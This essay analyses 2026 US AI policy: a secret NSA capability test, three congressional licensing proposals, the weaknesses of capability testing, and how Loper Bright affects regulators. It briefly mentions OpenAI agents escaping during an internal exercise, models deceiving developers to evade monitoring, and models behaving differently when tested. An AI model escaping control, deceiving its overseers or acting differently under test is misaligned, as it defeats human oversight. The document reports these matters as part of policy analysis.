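The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only." Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The order disclaims licensing, but the government has since forced one leading company to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to limit a release. On this view, developers who saw that happen will not treat the next request as optional. Lutnick's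 letter also used the word "license," because the controls required one for exports.

The comparison with licensing fairly describes the pressure on companies, but the arrangement lacks the protections that licensing can provide. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but the law sets out what the company must prove and lets it challenge a refusal. AI developers are formally free to release a model without asking, but they have no published criteria to meet and no assurance that permission will last. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested within days that the "chaotic" ban on Fable 5 might preview how the new order would work.

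In early December, the White House's SI Force, the AI task force that Trump set up in October, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Congress has passed no law requiring such audits.

### Does a secret test settle anything?

The administration reportedly finalized the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

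Although the test is secret, the NSA director can say definitively whether a given model meets the threshold, which nobody can do for AGI. A developer in the framework can ask for that answer before finishing the model. There are good reasons to keep the test secret. If the government published the tasks, they would end up in training data, and a model could score well by reproducing memorized answers. Some tasks may also involve unfixed software flaws.

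Those are stronger reasons to hide the questions than to hide the pass mark. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces a similar problem, because it requires power plants to be able to withstand an attack of a certain size. It publishes a general description of the attackers, including their weapons and inside help, and keeps the details secret. The NSA could likewise say that a model is covered when it can break into a hardened network without human help, while keeping the test networks secret.

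Without at least that much, the argument about where to draw the line continues only among people with security clearances. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is too low, whether it has changed since August, or whether two companies with similar models got the same answer. Members of Congress could demand a classified briefing, but they would have trouble basing a public law on it. Secrecy would also make it hard to spot favoritism, one of the main reasons courts object to vague laws.

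### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

By December 4, members of Congress had proposed three statutory versions. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government decides in advance.

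| Proposal | Which models | Who tests them | Main power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations (July text) | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards (revised version) |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | Independent verification organizations | Approval required before release |
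| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |

The FRONTIER Act has two versions, the July original and Trahan's revision. The original is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as its sponsors. Obernolte, one of those Republicans, is not formally a sponsor of the revision.

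The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses compute as a first filter. It then defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, which include a model giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

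The bill also deals sensibly with deception, which was a problem in the Sanders-Casar bill. Developers would have to prepare for models that deceive them to get around their controls or monitoring. This covers only deception that occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The requirement therefore excludes programs that bluff at poker and chatbots that novelists use to write fiction.

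The threshold for passing is much less definite. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would publish its own risk thresholds and test its models against them. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for these plans. At "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion or more in spending, a licensed verification organization would also judge whether the precautions were adequate. A developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a well-funded laboratory without a product would fall outside even the lower tier, much as it would avoid SB 53's heavier duties.

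Precautions are adequate under the July text if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and thinks a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the expected loss is

0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

and the model is acceptable. At 10 percent the expected loss is $100 billion, and it isn't. AI experts' estimates of the risk often differ by more than a factor of ten, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same test results.

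Supporters see the variety of verifiers as a strength. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the nonprofit Fathom, argues that AI is "hard to measure" and that fixed rules won't work, so independent verifiers should compete and answer for real-world outcomes. Under the July text, a verifier would lose its license if the models it approved turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good incentive to prevent ordinary failures, but the penalty would come too late in a catastrophe.

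Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If they are right, a statute that gave companies criteria and a way to appeal would be better than the current approach, even for companies that dislike licensing.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Because Maloy is a Utah Republican, SAFE was the only bipartisan proposal of the three in early December, counting the revised version of FRONTIER. Government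 evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. The earlier test matters because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal exercise.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Limits on inputs are practical because a company can count chips and operations. A limit on capability growth needs a unit of measurement, and the measured growth would depend largely on the test chosen. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose more than a hundredfold between May and September, but that does not mean AI became a hundred times more capable. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months, though the emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

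None of these descriptions uses AGI as the trigger, and the term is not among the 22 that the July FRONTIER text defines. It still appears in speeches. In September, Schiff (2026) asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* whether Congress was asleep "as we hurtle towards AGI and the unknown." The release announcing the MONITOR Act, as carried by Targeted News Service, refers instead to the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development.

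### What tests can miss

A capability test is most useful for ruling out danger. If a model can't break into any of the practice servers, it probably can't break into a harder one. Once models can break into all of them, the test can no longer rule out danger. Testers then need harder targets, which take longer to build and cost more to run. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that a new test may stay useful for only months, so a statute that named a particular test would soon be out of date.

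Low scores can also mislead, because testers may not bring out a model's full ability. Suppose a model took a hacking test with two software setups, its scores were as far apart as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, and the legal limit lay between them. A regulator who used only the weaker setup would pass the model as safe, but a customer with better software could then push it over the limit. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

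Developers can also change a model after the test. The July FRONTIER text treats a change as a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune a model and releasing its weights. Releasing weights is the harder case because a company can't recall them once people have downloaded them.

Every capability threshold also depends on someone having anticipated the danger. The NSA's benchmark won't detect an ability to manipulate elections. SAFE's evaluators might notice it if they worked inside the company and had time to explore. That is a reason to use evaluators with broad access rather than a fixed test, but their judgment would be harder for a developer to predict and for a court to review.

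For these reasons, a test that finds a dangerous capability should count for more than one that doesn't. A model that breaks into a hardened server under supervision has the ability, but a failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with that software in that number of attempts. Regulators should set the threshold well below the level they fear and repeat the test after major changes.

### *Loper Bright* and the power to define

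Whichever bill Congress chose, someone would have to interpret it. For forty years, that was often the agency in charge. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read the statute differently.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) was about herring boats. A federal law allowed the government to require observers on fishing vessels, but it didn't say whether Atlantic herring fishermen had to pay for them. The fisheries agency decided that they did, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The Supreme Court used the case to overrule *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they can consider an agency's view without having to adopt it. (The SAFE AI Act's sponsors might want to say who pays for the evaluators inside AI companies.)

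Suppose a law covered models with "dangerous cyber capabilities," and the Commerce Department interpreted that as the ability to break into half of a set of test servers. Under *Chevron*, a developer challenging that reading would have had to show that it was unreasonable. Now a judge would choose the best reading, probably after hearing from experts on both sides, and a judge in another part of the country might choose differently.

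Congress can avoid much of this by explicitly delegating the decision to the agency. The Court said in *Loper Bright* that a statute may give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. A judge then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that power and had good reasons for its choice. In the example, Congress could add that the department "shall by regulation establish the tests and scores" that determine what counts as dangerous. The developer could still sue, but the judge would review the department's choice of score instead of picking one.

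The July FRONTIER text contains a delegation of this kind. The under secretary "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. That official could therefore raise the compute threshold to 10^27 operations for sound reasons, but could not lower it to 10^25 to catch smaller models with dangerous skills, however strong the evidence. This fits poorly with the bill's instruction to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency, since those advances make smaller models more dangerous. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the rulemaking power as "narrow," so the limit may be deliberate, but replacing "increase" with "adjust" would allow reductions too.

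Even when Congress expressly delegates a decision to an agency, it has to give the agency a principle to follow, and courts expect especially clear language before they let an agency make decisions of vast economic importance. An order to slow down the whole AI industry would surely be such a decision. The SAFE draft's specific wording about growth in capabilities would hold up better in court than a general instruction to keep AI safe.

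None of this would have helped Anthropic much in June. *Loper Bright* relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, and in 2018 Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that act's judicial review provisions. Order 14409 also says it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged a model can ask the agency to reconsider, but the order provides no appeal to anyone else.
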